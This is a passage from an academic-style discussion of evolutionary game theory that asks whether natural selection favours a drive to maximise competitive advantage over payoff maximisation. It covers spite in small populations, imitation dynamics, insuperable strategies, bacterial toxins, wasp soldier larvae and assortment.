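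The answer would be different if an individual's survival depended on how it compared with its current opponent. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, study a population in which pairs meet at random and the individual with the lower payoff may switch to its opponent's type. The larger the gap between the two payoffs, the more likely the switch. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff of type i against type j, the share of type i changes at the rate

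ẋᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ xⱼ (aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

This equation subtracts the opponent's payoff from a type's own payoff, whereas the standard replicator equation subtracts the population average. A type can therefore grow by lowering its opponent's payoff.

Morgan and Steiglitz apply the equation to the hawk–dove game. Two doves share a resource equally, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight over it, which reduces their combined payoff. In their simulations, the resource was worth 0.4, the loss from a fight was 0.6, and the population was 1,000. Under the standard rule, the population settled at 667 hawks. Giving the comparison with the opponent a weight of one tenth raised this to 815, and a weight of one fifth eliminated the doves. Beyond 667 hawks, an individual would get a higher average payoff as a dove, but a hawk still gets more than any dove it meets. Morgan and Steiglitz expect the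 weight to be small in nature.

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto prove a more general result in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* (2021), for people who copy an opponent who has just done better than them. The result applies to the harmer if we treat the choice as a two-player game in which each player can either refrain from harm or give up 1 unit of their own payoff to destroy 5 of the other's. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

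| | Rival refrains | Rival harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 5 |
| Harm | 9 | 4 |

Refraining scores 1 more in both columns, so harming is strictly dominated. But when a harmer meets someone who refrains, the harmer gets 9 and the other gets 5. People who refrain will therefore sometimes copy harmers, but harmers will never copy them. In the end everyone harms and gets 4, when they could all have had 10 by refraining. Bilancini and colleagues call a strategy *supreme* if it outscores every opponent who plays something different. They prove that a supreme strategy takes over whenever at least one person starts out using it, even if it is strictly dominated.

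This is a good reason to expect competitive habits among people who judge themselves by their opponents. It doesn't show that a gene can spread while lowering its bearers' expected offspring. If the loser of a contest dies and the winner's young take its place, those young should be included in the winner's count of offspring. The numbers in the hawk–dove table are then only contest scores, and an animal that sacrifices some of its score to win may be increasing its expected offspring. In such a population, harming one rival greatly affects the harmer's own reproduction, which premise 1 rules out.

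### What others know

The dominance argument assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. That is plausible for a single act, but a drive lasts longer, and others may find out about it and change their behaviour in response. If rivals gave up their food as soon as they recognised an advantage maximiser, the drive would bring in food that a payoff maximiser in the same position would not get.

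Premise 2 excludes this possibility by requiring that two individuals who act alike receive the same treatment, whatever their drives. It still allows others to react to what an individual does. A victim may hit back, for instance, and a payoff maximiser will take that into account before attacking.

Economists have proved results close to the dominance argument for hidden drives. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that when a society divides into many groups whose members interact without knowing one another's preferences, a population of individuals who care only about their own payoffs can resist small numbers of other types in "essentially any standard environment". The population may not be able to resist them if people can observe one another's preferences.

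In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) reach a similar conclusion for pairs of individuals who meet at random. In their model, individuals know how common each type is in the population but not which type they have met, so they treat a rare mutant as they treat everyone else. If everyone else maximises payoff, the mutant can at best equal their payoff. The result applies to altruists and people who dislike inequality as well as to advantage maximisers, because it depends on how a drive makes its bearer behave, not on the drive's aim.

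### How strict is the dominance?

Given the first two premises, the third is nearly true by definition. A payoff maximiser chooses the act with the highest payoff, so an individual with any other drive can at best choose the same act. This assumes that both judge the consequences equally well. If payoff maximisers regularly overestimated the rewards of sharing, for example, a competitive drive might happen to offset the error.

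How much the advantage maximiser loses depends on how often the drives lead to different acts. If they differ in one encounter in fifty, and each difference lowers the advantage maximiser's payoff by 1, its average payoff per encounter is 0.02 lower. As long as the rate of such encounters stays above some minimum, the shortfall persists, and selection removes the drive to maximise advantage from a large population.

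A drive to maximise advantage and a drive to maximise payoff lead to the same behaviour when two individuals compete for a fixed prize, like the two hyenas pulling at one carcass. *Is Stupidity Strength?* gives the example of male bowerbirds, which wreck the structures that other males build to attract females. Wrecking a rival's structure makes the male's own more attractive by comparison and brings him more matings, so a payoff maximiser would do it too, even though it looks like spite. Adding competitors doesn't separate the drives either. If ten animals divide a fixed total and each regards the other nine as its rivals, each can increase its advantage only by getting more for itself.

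But competing usually uses up resources, and then the two drives can lead to different behaviour even when the prize is fixed. In the spending contest described earlier, with a prize of 100, two payoff maximisers spend 25 each and win half the time, for an average payoff of 25 after spending. An advantage maximiser that expects its rival to spend 25 will spend about 46. It wins about 65 per cent of the time and its average payoff is 19, while its rival's is 10. It finishes 9 ahead of its rival but gets 6 less than a payoff maximiser would have in its place.

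An advantage maximiser would refuse a bargain if its rival stood to gain more from it, and chances to do so may be more common than chances to attack. Animals that huddle, groom each other or hunt together meet such offers all the time, so an advantage maximiser in a social species would probably lose most by refusing help. In a solitary species whose members meet only to dispute food or mates, the drive could make very little difference to payoff.

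When the drive makes no difference to payoff, it *drifts*, which means that its share of the population changes only by chance. In a population of 1,000, a single mutant with such a drive has one chance in 1,000 of eventually being the ancestor of everyone. Chance also outweighs selection when the difference is tiny. If the drives lead to different acts in only one encounter in 10,000, and the payoff in that encounter is a tenth lower, relative fitness falls by 0.00001. A population of 1,000 is far too small for selection to act reliably on that difference.

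Alger and Weibull make the same point about what they call behavioural clones. For any drive that has taken over a population, one can describe another that would produce the same behaviour, and selection can't keep the second drive out because it earns the same payoff. An advantage maximiser may be a clone of a payoff maximiser as long as its species encounters only fixed prizes. An animal with no general drive may also be a clone, if its fixed habits happen to suit every situation it encounters. The dominance argument therefore gives a reason to expect behaviour that maximises payoff in recurring situations, but leaves open which drive, if any, produces that behaviour.

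### The argument for a drive to win

An equally simple argument supports the opposite conclusion. Fixed traits, such as always attacking or always retreating, serve an animal well in some situations and badly in others. An animal that always picked the winning act would do as well as one with a fixed trait wherever that trait works, and better wherever it doesn't. Its strategy would therefore dominate every fixed trait, so selection should favour a general drive to win.

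This argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "winning". If the winning act is the one that puts the animal furthest ahead of its rival, then in the game where each player can refrain or harm, the winning act is to harm. But an animal that always refrains gets 1 more than one that harms, whatever its rival does, so the animal that always wins does not dominate the one that always refrains. If the winning act is instead the one with the highest payoff, the argument is much stronger, but it describes an animal that maximises its payoff rather than its lead over its rival.

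Even a payoff maximiser needs to know which act is best, and this often depends on what others are about to do. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, constructed a case in which optimisers fail to displace individuals with a bad fixed habit. They added a fourth strategy to a version of rock–paper–scissors that is never the best choice, whatever the population is doing. Some individuals inherit the habit of always playing this fourth strategy. The rest are optimisers, who inherit the rule of playing whatever would have done best against the previous period's population.

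A player with the fixed habit gets 1.1 from meeting an optimiser and nothing from meeting its own kind. An optimiser gets 0.1 from meeting a player with the habit and 1 from meeting another optimiser, because two optimisers follow the same rule and so make the same move. When each type makes up half the population, both average 0.55. If the optimisers rise to 60 per cent, they average 0.64 and the others 0.66, so the optimisers' share falls. The two types end up in equal numbers.

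The optimisers do badly because their information is one period old and they all act on it in the same way. An individual that knew what the optimisers were about to play could choose the move that beats it, which has a payoff of 2.35, and would average about 1.2. The argument for a drive to win assumes this kind of foresight. It also assumes that the ability to work out the best act does not itself reduce fitness, that mutation can produce it, and that rivals don't exploit it. A rival committed to fighting, for example, can take food from any animal that it knows will back down when backing down is the better option.

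The dominance argument requires less, because it compares one general drive with another. Both animals can have the same knowledge and powers of calculation, and differ only in what they aim at. If calculation is a burden, it is probably a greater one for the advantage maximiser, which has to estimate its rival's payoff as well as its own. Both arguments can be right, since a general drive may do better than fixed habits when good information is easy to get, and payoff maximising may still do better than advantage maximising.

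### Which conditions deny which premise

The dominance argument can fail in several ways, and they affect different premises.

- **Small populations and local competition** deny premise 1. If an individual competes with only a few others, each of them makes up a large part of the average that matters. Gardner and West, in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), found that earlier models in which spite spread had often assumed local competition without saying so.
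- **Encounters that are not random** also deny premise 1. If harmers mostly meet individuals of other types, the harm falls on their competitors and seldom on their own kind. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, note that earlier work had already shown how this can lead to the evolution of costly harm.
- **Drives that rivals can see** deny premise 2, since rivals may give way to an individual that they know to be competitive. Repeated encounters can have the same effect, because rivals can learn about a drive from past behaviour.
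- **A life made up of fixed prizes** removes the cost in premise 3, and the drive drifts.
- **Copying one's opponents or the majority** denies premise 4 for habits that people learn from one another. For inherited traits, shared luck can do so as well.
- **Limits on what selection can build** leave premise 4 true but without effect. If no mutation has produced a general payoff maximiser, nothing displaces the advantage maximiser. The same limits may prevent a general advantage maximiser from appearing in the first place.

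## Small populations and local competition

An individual that gives up 1 to make a rival lose 5 falls below the average in a population of 1,000 but rises above it in a population of three. Premise 1 of the dominance argument, that harm to one rival hardly changes the average, therefore fails when an individual competes with few enough others. Few species have populations that small, but many live in groups whose members compete mostly with one another.

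### How small is small enough?

Let N individuals all have the same payoff. One of them then pays c to inflict a loss of h on one of the other N − 1. Its own payoff falls by c, and the average payoff of the others falls by h/(N − 1). The harmer's relative success therefore rises exactly when

h/(N − 1) > c

With c = 1 and h = 5, the harmer gains in populations of up to 5, breaks even in a population of 6 and loses in larger ones. In the table, everyone starts with 10 and the habitat has room for N adults in the next generation.

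| N | Harmer's payoff | Average payoff of the others | Harmer's expected surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.75 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.44 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9.995 | 0.90 |

The threshold stays the same when several individuals harm others, each choosing its victim at random. In a population of five, harmers average 0.25 more than those who refrain, however many of each there are. If harming spreads to the whole population, everyone gets 4 instead of 10.

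Harming is still strictly dominated here, as it is in a large population, which means that an individual would always get more by not harming. But selection depends on how an individual does compared with others living at the same time. In a large population, harming also lowers an individual's payoff relative to the others, because its act barely changes their average. In a population of five, an individual that switches to harming loses 1, but the other four lose an average of 1.25 each, so it gains relative to them.

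In his 1970 paper on spite, Hamilton derived the same threshold from relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the actor's genes than an average member of the population. An individual's relatedness to itself is 1, and its average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is 0. If r is its average relatedness to the other N − 1 individuals, then 1 + (N − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(N − 1). Under Hamilton's rule, a trait spreads when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the actor. A harmful act has a benefit of −h, and multiplying this by −1/(N − 1) gives h/(N − 1), so the act is again favoured when h/(N − 1) > c.

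Chance matters a great deal in such small populations, however. If the five individuals reproduce one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs, and each newborn replaces a random individual, a single harmer has a 21.4 per cent chance of eventually being the ancestor of everyone. Selection favours the harmer only slightly, since a mutant whose trait made no difference would have a 20 per cent chance.

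### Stability against a single mutant

The usual test of whether a trait is evolutionarily stable assumes an infinite population, in which a lone mutant cannot affect the average payoff of the others. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the test to populations of any size. Under the extended test, a strategy s is stable if a single mutant among N − 1 individuals playing s never has a higher average payoff than they do.

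A mutant that also played s would tie with the others, so the best lead any mutant can achieve against a stable strategy is zero. Therefore, s is stable exactly when playing it maximises an individual's payoff minus the average payoff of the others, given that the others play s. This difference is the individual's competitive advantage over the rest of the population. Schaffer calls the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and shows that it becomes more spiteful as the population shrinks.

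In the population of five, refraining is unstable because a single harmer gets 9 while the others average 8.75. Harming is stable because an individual that stopped would raise its own payoff from 4 to 5, but the other four would then get 5.25 each, as they would have one fewer attacker. In the spending contest for a prize of 100, the stable bid for two competitors is 50 each, compared with 25 at the Nash equilibrium, so together they spend the whole value of the prize.

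A population of two is the simplest case. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) replace each payoff in a symmetric game with the player's lead over the opponent. One player's lead is the other's deficit, so the new game is zero-sum even if both players could gain in the original. They prove that at least one action is stable in Schaffer's sense unless every action loses to some other in the new game, as in rock–paper–scissors. A game with only two actions always has a stable one.

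Schaffer turned to firms in 1989, and economists have found the same effect among them. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and copy whichever of them earned most in the previous period, in a market where the price falls as total output rises. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, give an example with three firms where production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus total output.

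| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | highest joint profit |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | Nash equilibrium |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | price equals the cost of one more unit |

Suppose all three firms produce 30 and one tries 31. The price drops to 29. That firm's profit falls from 900 to 899, but each rival's profit falls to 870. The firm producing 31 now earns the most, so the others copy it. The same thing happens at every later step until each firm produces 40. If one firm then cuts back to 39, the price rises to 1 and the firm earns 39, but its rivals earn 40, so nobody copies the cut. Occasional experiments combined with imitation therefore lead to the competitive price, which economists normally expect only in markets with many firms.

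Each of these three firms copies what seems to work. Although none aims to beat the others, they reach the same result as three firms trying to maximise their competitive advantage.

Apesteguia and colleagues tested the prediction on 45 students in groups of three, over 60 rounds. The students did not know how their payoffs depended on their choices, but after each round they saw what the others in their group had chosen and earned. The most common output was 40, and profits were about 40 per cent below the Nash level. Average output, however, was about 34, less than halfway from the Nash output to the competitive output. In eight of the fifteen groups, one member received a fixed bonus each round. The bonus made no significant difference, although in theory it should upset the result, because a member who earns most through the bonus will attract imitators whatever they produce.

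In earlier experiments reviewed by Apesteguia and colleagues, people who had only the information needed to find their own best reply settled at the Nash equilibrium. The experiments suggest that also seeing rivals' choices and profits makes people more competitive. This effect may not last, though. In an experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, people were drawn to imitation only at first.

### Strategies that cannot lose

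Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy *insuperable* if a player who uses it never gets less than the opponent, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game, writing π(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against y, the strategy x is insuperable if

π(x, y) ≥ π(y, x) for every y

They prove that at least one player in any two-player game with a finite number of actions has such a strategy, and that both players do if the game is symmetric. The proof uses the players' leads instead of their payoffs. A standard result about linear inequalities implies that either one player has a strategy that always leaves it strictly ahead, or the other has one that never leaves it behind. In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, so if one has such a strategy, the other does too.

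Like a supreme strategy, an insuperable one may be strictly dominated. The table gives the row player's payoffs in one of their examples.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Play 2 | 4 | 8 |

Strategy 2 does better in both columns, so it strictly dominates strategy 1. But when the two strategies meet, strategy 1 gets 5 and strategy 2 gets 4, so only strategy 1 is insuperable. In a population of two, one of each type, strategy 1 has a 5/9 chance of taking over. It loses this advantage in a population of three, where an individual playing strategy 1 averages 5 and its two companions playing strategy 2 average 6 each. Chalub and Souza give a general formula for games of this kind, with two critical population sizes. Selection favours the insuperable strategy below the smaller size and the dominant strategy above the larger. Here the critical sizes are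 2 and 3.

The insuperable strategy can also be a mixture. Chalub and Souza describe a game with three strategies in which the third strictly dominates the other two, yet loses to the first, earning 3 to its opponent's 4. The first loses to the second, and the second to the third. A player can be sure of not falling behind on average only by choosing each strategy a third of the time, so a habit of always playing the same one would not be enough.

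The hawk–dove game has a less abrupt changeover. Chalub and Souza set the value of the resource at 3 and the cost of a fight at 10, so two hawks lose 3.5 each on average when they meet. In a large population, selection would keep hawks to about 30 per cent. In a population of two, a lone hawk can meet only a dove, so it always wins. Chalub and Souza calculated the probability that a single hawk's descendants would take over a population of doves. In small populations, this probability is higher than it would be by chance alone, but it is lower once the population exceeds 13. That threshold depends on how strongly the game affects reproduction, and a standard approximation for very weak selection puts it at 20.

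Chalub and Souza concede that evidence on population size and aggression is scarce. Members of small populations are often close relatives, which tends to make them less aggressive and may hide the effect of population size.

Their example of a *public goods game* shows how much the threshold depends on who suffers the harm. Each of N players may put 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. If r is greater than N, contributors get back more than they put in. With r = 5 and four players, a player who withholds loses 0.25, but each of the other three loses 1.25, so the player who withholds finishes 1 ahead of anyone who contributes. Each rival bears the full loss, rather than 1/(N − 1) of it. An act that hurts the whole population can therefore succeed in a population of any size, provided that each of the others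 loses more than the actor does. Many animals can do this kind of harm to a small group, though few can do it to a whole species.

### Small groups in a large species

Whether selection favours harming others depends on how many others an individual's offspring compete with. Suppose a species of a million forms random groups of n in each generation, and every group sends the same number of adults into the next. A harmer then competes only with the rest of its group, so the threshold applies with n in place of N. In groups of five, an act that lowers the harmer's fitness by 1 and a neighbour's by 5 will spread through the whole species. Because the species is large, chance no longer outweighs the harmer's small gain.

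Gardner and West's 2004 paper on the scale of competition covers the cases between purely local and species-wide competition. Suppose that a fraction a of the competition is within the group and the rest is with the species at large. In the numerical example, the harmer's expected number of surviving offspring is 9 / (10 − 6a/n), which exceeds 1 only when n is less than 6a. If all competition is local, the harmer gains in groups of up to 5. If half is local, it gains only in groups of 2, and if a third or less is local, it doesn't gain at all. Living in a small group is therefore not enough to favour harming if offspring disperse widely before they compete, because they then compete as they would in a large population.

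Competition is most local when individuals compete one-to-one for survival. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, where the loser of a contest may switch to the winner's type, the weight given to the opponent's payoff plays the same role as 1/(N − 1) does in a small population. The weight of one fifth that eliminated the doves corresponds to a population of six. A weight of 1 corresponds to a population of two, and at that weight a rare hawk can invade an infinite population of doves. Morgan and Steiglitz conclude that biologists should look for spite towards random victims where the results of one-to-one contests strongly affect survival.

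A simulation by Chalub and Souza has the same feature. They started with 42,000 players of the ultimatum game, in which each pair had a sum of 20 to divide. At each step two random players met, and the one with the higher payoff replaced the other. Players who offered more than half disappeared first, followed by those who would accept less than half. The survivors offered 10 or less and demanded 10 or more, so many of the possible pairings would leave both players with nothing.

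### Hamilton's spite and Wilson's spite

Biologists have disagreed about why harm of this kind spreads. Hamilton argued that it spreads when the victims are less related to the harmer than the average individual is, because hurting them removes competing genes. Edward O. Wilson suggested in 1975 that spite spreads when it allows a relative of the harmer to prosper. Some later writers treated these as different mechanisms.

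Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter argue in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that spite and altruism are two descriptions of one process. If the size of a population is fixed, every place that one family loses in the next generation goes to another. Their example has four adults, two grey and two white, that would each produce two young. In the spiteful version, a grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both young of a white adult, leaving three grey young and two white. In the altruistic version, it gives up one to help the other grey adult produce five, leaving six grey and four white. Either way, 60 per cent of the young are grey, and grey young can expect to fill 60 per cent of the four places in the next generation.

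Lehmann and colleagues also distinguish the number of young an individual produces from the number that reach adulthood. They classify an act as selfish if it reduces the number produced but increases the number that survive by reducing competition. The harmer in a population of five gives up a tenth of its payoff, for example, but expects slightly more surviving offspring than if it did no harm. A payoff maximiser that counted only surviving offspring would therefore also harm, without any interest in finishing ahead of others.

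One model describes a species divided into many groups of fixed size. Some of the young move to other groups, and carriers of a harmful trait can recognise newcomers and attack them, at a risk to themselves. Small groups and low migration favour the trait. Depending on group size and migration rate, it spreads because attackers gain places either for their own young or for close relatives. The trait is spite in the strict sense only in the second case.

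### The cost of generous neighbours

Patrick Forber and Rory Smead described a paradox in 2014. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon 2023) explains it and tries to soften it. In their model, prosocial individuals give a benefit to whomever they meet, while spiteful individuals accept a loss of *a* to withhold it. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Meets prosocial | Meets spiteful |
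|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | b | 1 |
| Spiteful | b − a | 1 − a |

Spite is strictly dominated because it lowers an individual's own payoff by a against either type. Yet in a population of N individuals, it has the higher average payoff whenever b > a(N − 1) + 1. This is the earlier threshold in another form, because withholding the benefit reduces the other individual's payoff by b − 1. With a = 0.1 and N = 100, selection favours spite once b exceeds 10.9. With N = 25, b need only exceed 3.4. Spite spreads more easily when cooperation is more valuable, because withholding it does more damage.

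This happens because an individual cannot meet itself. In a mixed population of 100, a prosocial individual therefore has one fewer potential prosocial partner than a spiteful individual does. This difference is tiny, but it matters if each meeting with a prosocial partner brings a large enough benefit.

Chance also matters more as b grows. If b is 100 and a is 0.1, the loss from being spiteful is proportionally so small that selection between the two types is very weak. Forber and Smead repeated their simulations without the effect of small numbers, so that selection always opposed spite. Spite generally took over less often than before, but it still did so more often as b increased, approaching half of all populations.

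Heydon adds effects that occur when two individuals of the same type meet. In one version, two spiteful individuals fight and each loses a further c. Spite then has the higher payoff only if b > a(N − 1) + 1 + c(S − 1), where S is the number of spiteful individuals. With a = 0.1, N = 100, b = 26 and c = 1, spite does better while no more than 16 of the 100 are spiteful. These fights therefore stop spite from taking over by selection, but they don't stop it from invading, because a single spiteful mutant has no other spiteful individual to fight.

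In Heydon's other version, two prosocial individuals who meet each gain an extra d, as hunting partners might. This protects a prosocial population. With d = 1 and the same values of a and N, a lone spiteful mutant does better than its neighbours only if b is above 108.9. But it does little for a few prosocial individuals in a spiteful population, because they rarely meet each other. Heydon calls both versions partial solutions, and neither removes the role of chance when b is large.

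### Spite in the ultimatum game

In models of the ultimatum game, a player who offers little and demands a lot is often classified as spiteful, because such a player makes many deals fail. Forber and Smead found that this kind of spite could help fair behaviour to evolve when individuals met their own type less often than expected by chance. In two recent models, spite arises without that condition or a small population.

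In *Prejudice driven spite*, some players treat their own kind better than they treat others. As the population grows, spite becomes rarer if prejudice is weak, as the threshold would suggest, but more common if prejudice is strong. The spiteful share jumps at a critical level of prejudice, and the jump is larger in a population of 100 than in one of 10 or 20, with about half of the population ending up spiteful.

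The payoffs explain the jump. Spiteful players offer 0.1 of the sum and demand 0.5. When two prejudiced ones meet, each raises its offer and lowers its demand by an amount e, which measures the strength of the prejudice. If e is below 0.2, the offer falls short of the demand and both get nothing. When e reaches 0.2, the offer and the demand both equal 0.3, so prejudiced spiteful players make deals with one another while refusing many offers from outsiders. The jump disappeared when prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but did not also favour their own kind. The behaviour that spreads is therefore closer to exclusive cooperation within a group than to a willingness to lose in order to hurt others.

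*Stochastic ultimatum game*, published by Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty in July 2026, models repeated bargaining between the owner of a resource and someone who can harvest it. Each deal uses up part of the resource, and each failed deal gives it time to recover. If the resource grows back slowly, players in large populations often refuse each other when it is low and divide it equally when it is plentiful. In populations of about 10, chance hides most of this pattern. Refusing a deal lowers both players' immediate payoffs but makes later deals larger. A patient player who only wanted to maximise their own payoff might refuse for the same reason, so the model gives little support to the idea that selection favours a drive for competitive advantage.

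### Bacteria, wasps and people

Bacteria provide the clearest biological evidence. Many strains release toxins called bacteriocins that kill competing bacteria. *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density* notes that toxin-producing strains grow more slowly than non-producing ones, and that in some cases the cell releasing the toxin dies. According to *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach*, the gene for a bacteriocin is closely linked to a gene for immunity to it. The toxin therefore spares the producer's relatives, which can use the resources dead competitors leave behind.

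The scale of competition matters here, as the theory predicts. In models of a shaken flask, where all the cells mix, toxin producers lose to cells that resist the toxin without using resources to make it. These resistant cells are like the bystanders in the population of 1,000. On a surface such as an agar plate, cells compete mainly with their neighbours, and producers can persist alongside sensitive strains. A local cluster of producers can also build up an effective dose, which a few producers scattered through a flask can't.

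Models also predict that infections contain the most toxin when relatedness between strains is intermediate. With few relatives present, hardly any of them benefit from the killing, and if nearly all the bacteria are relatives, there are few competitors to kill. Since bacteria that fight each other grow less, their hosts should survive better. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports two studies in which hosts infected with several toxin-producing strains died less often than hosts infected with only one. This supports the prediction about host survival, but host deaths are only indirect evidence of whether a toxin benefits the genes that produce it.

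The other well-known case is *Copidosoma floridanum*, a wasp that lays its eggs inside the eggs of moths. A single wasp egg can divide into more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals, as *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* describes. Most become ordinary larvae, but some become sterile, large-jawed soldiers that attack competitors inside the growing caterpillar. A mother commonly lays one male and one female egg in the same host, and the female soldiers kill many of their brothers. The soldiers never reproduce, but their identical sisters benefit.

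If this is spite, soldiers should attack distant relatives more than close ones. Earlier observations had suggested that they do, but Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, found that soldiers attacked closer relatives more. They let some of a group of genetically identical sister wasps lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. They mated other sisters with males of either their own strain or a different one, producing females that were more or less closely related to the males from the unfertilised eggs. They then placed a soldier in a small well with developing tissue of the opposite sex and watched for an hour.

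In 244 such encounters, split evenly between the two levels of relatedness, female soldiers attacked more often than males, and soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often. In another 63 trials that paired two soldiers, neither attacked the other. Dunn and colleagues had to use soldiers that emerge late in the host's development. These soldiers mainly fight other species and may be poor at telling their relatives apart, so the result weakens the case for spite but does not rule it out.

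*Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* (2019) offers another explanation for the deaths of the males. Wasps from one brood often mate with each other, and a few males can fertilise many females. The paper's model predicts that killing about 94 to 98 per cent of the males is best for both sexes, which agrees well with field counts. The dead males' genes survive in their identical brothers, who each have more females to mate with. If this is correct, the best-known animal example of spite is closer to a solution to overcrowding that benefits the victims' genes too.

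People can have different motives for the same costly act. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments in which participants played the ultimatum game and also divided money with someone who could not refuse. Some of those who rejected low offers divided the money fairly, while others, whom the researchers describe as spiteful, did not. A rejected offer is thus weak evidence of a competitive drive, and even the spiteful group may have learned its habits rather than inherited them genetically.

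### A drive, or particular harmful acts?

Selection favours a general drive to maximise competitive advantage in one situation, when a closed population is small and all its members take part in every encounter. Selection then favours whatever most increases an individual's payoff relative to the average of the others, which is also what an advantage maximiser tries to increase. The drive would therefore do better than payoff maximising wherever the two led to different acts.

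But animals usually meet only some of their competitors at a time. Suppose five individuals compete for places and meet in pairs. Under selection, a rival's payoff has a quarter of the weight of an individual's own, because the rival is one of four competitors. An advantage maximiser gives the two payoffs equal weight. It would give up 1 unit of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 3, but this lowers the average payoff of its four competitors by only 0.75, so it ends up 0.25 worse off relative to them. A drive to maximise advantage within each pair matches selection only when the two individuals have no other competitors.

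A better drive would give less weight to a rival's losses when there are more competitors or when less of the competition is local. An animal whose group grew from 5 to 20 would have to become much less willing to harm rivals, and one whose young began to disperse widely would have to stop harming them almost entirely. If group size and dispersal stayed the same for many generations, a simple habit of harming rivals in the right circumstances would work just as well.

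The biological examples look like such habits. Some bacterial populations evolve to adjust their toxin production to the local density of cells. This is a response to one cue, and the cell does not need to estimate how far ahead of its competitors it is. Wasp soldiers do little besides bite, so their behaviour gives little evidence of whether they have a wider aim.

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, come closer to modelling a drive, because they ask which preferences are stable, in Schaffer's sense, among a few players such as neighbouring countries. Players with stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept at a Nash equilibrium, and fight instead. But their model covers only one kind of decision, whether to fight or share, and assumes that suitable preferences are available for selection to act on. A preference that suits a region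 with three countries would also be too warlike for one with thirty.

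## Encounters that are not random

A strictly dominated strategy is sure to earn a lower average payoff than the strategy that dominates it only if users of both meet the same mix of opponents. Where relatives live close together, or individuals choose whom they interact with, each type meets a different mix. A dominated strategy can then spread, even in a very large population. *Assortment* is the tendency of individuals to meet their own type more often than they would by chance. If they meet their own type less often than that, assortment is negative.

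### A Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 3 and 0. Suppose that a share r of each individual's encounters is with its own type, and that the rest are with individuals drawn at random from a large population, of whom a share p cooperate. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, but a defector meets one with probability only (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are

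cooperators: 3 × [r + (1 − r)p]

defectors: 1 + 4 × (1 − r)p

and cooperators do better by 3r − 1 − (1 − r)p. When cooperators are very rare, p is close to zero, so they do better than defectors if r is above 1/3. The defectors get 1 from each other, while the few cooperators get 3 in a share r of their encounters and nothing in the rest.

Cooperators need more assortment to take over completely, with r at least 1/2, because defectors find more cooperators to exploit as cooperation becomes common. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types coexist. With r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators, where both types have an average payoff of 1.8.

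This doesn't contradict the elimination proof, which assumes that one type earns less than the other in every possible population. A strictly dominated row in the payoff table guarantees this only when individuals meet at random. Sober imagines a law that forces all drivers to do the same thing. That is the extreme case, r = 1, in which only the outcomes on the table's diagonal can occur.

In this game, assortment lets cooperators displace both of the drives that the dominance argument compares, because both lead to defection. A payoff maximiser that takes its opponent's behaviour as given always defects. An advantage maximiser also always defects, because defecting puts it 5 ahead of a cooperator and level with a defector, whereas cooperating would leave it level with a cooperator and 5 behind a defector. Assortment therefore harms the advantage maximiser, which should win according to the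 dominance argument, without helping the payoff maximiser.

### Skyrms on dominance

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected this calculation with a dispute about rational choice in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). In Leonard Savage's decision theory, an agent weights each result of an act by the probability of the circumstances that would produce it, and uses the same probabilities for every act. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision*, the agent uses the probability of the circumstances *given* the act. The two methods agree when acts and circumstances are independent.

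Suppose half the population cooperates and r = 0.6. Under Savage's method, both types have an even chance of meeting a cooperator, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. Under Jeffrey's, a cooperator has an 80 per cent chance of meeting another and a defector only a 20 per cent chance, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. The two types actually receive the second pair of payoffs, so cooperation spreads. Skyrms therefore argues that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters. Dominance reasoning is valid under Savage's method, but under Jeffrey's it can fail when the act is correlated with the circumstances, and selection can then establish a strictly dominated strategy.

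Many philosophers object to Jeffrey's method as advice. They see no reason for me to cooperate if my cooperating is a sign that my opponent will cooperate but does not cause it. The objection does not apply to the evolutionary calculation, in which nobody deliberates and the correlation is a fact about who meets whom. Sober has examined whether this difference matters for models of rational agents.

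### When opposites meet

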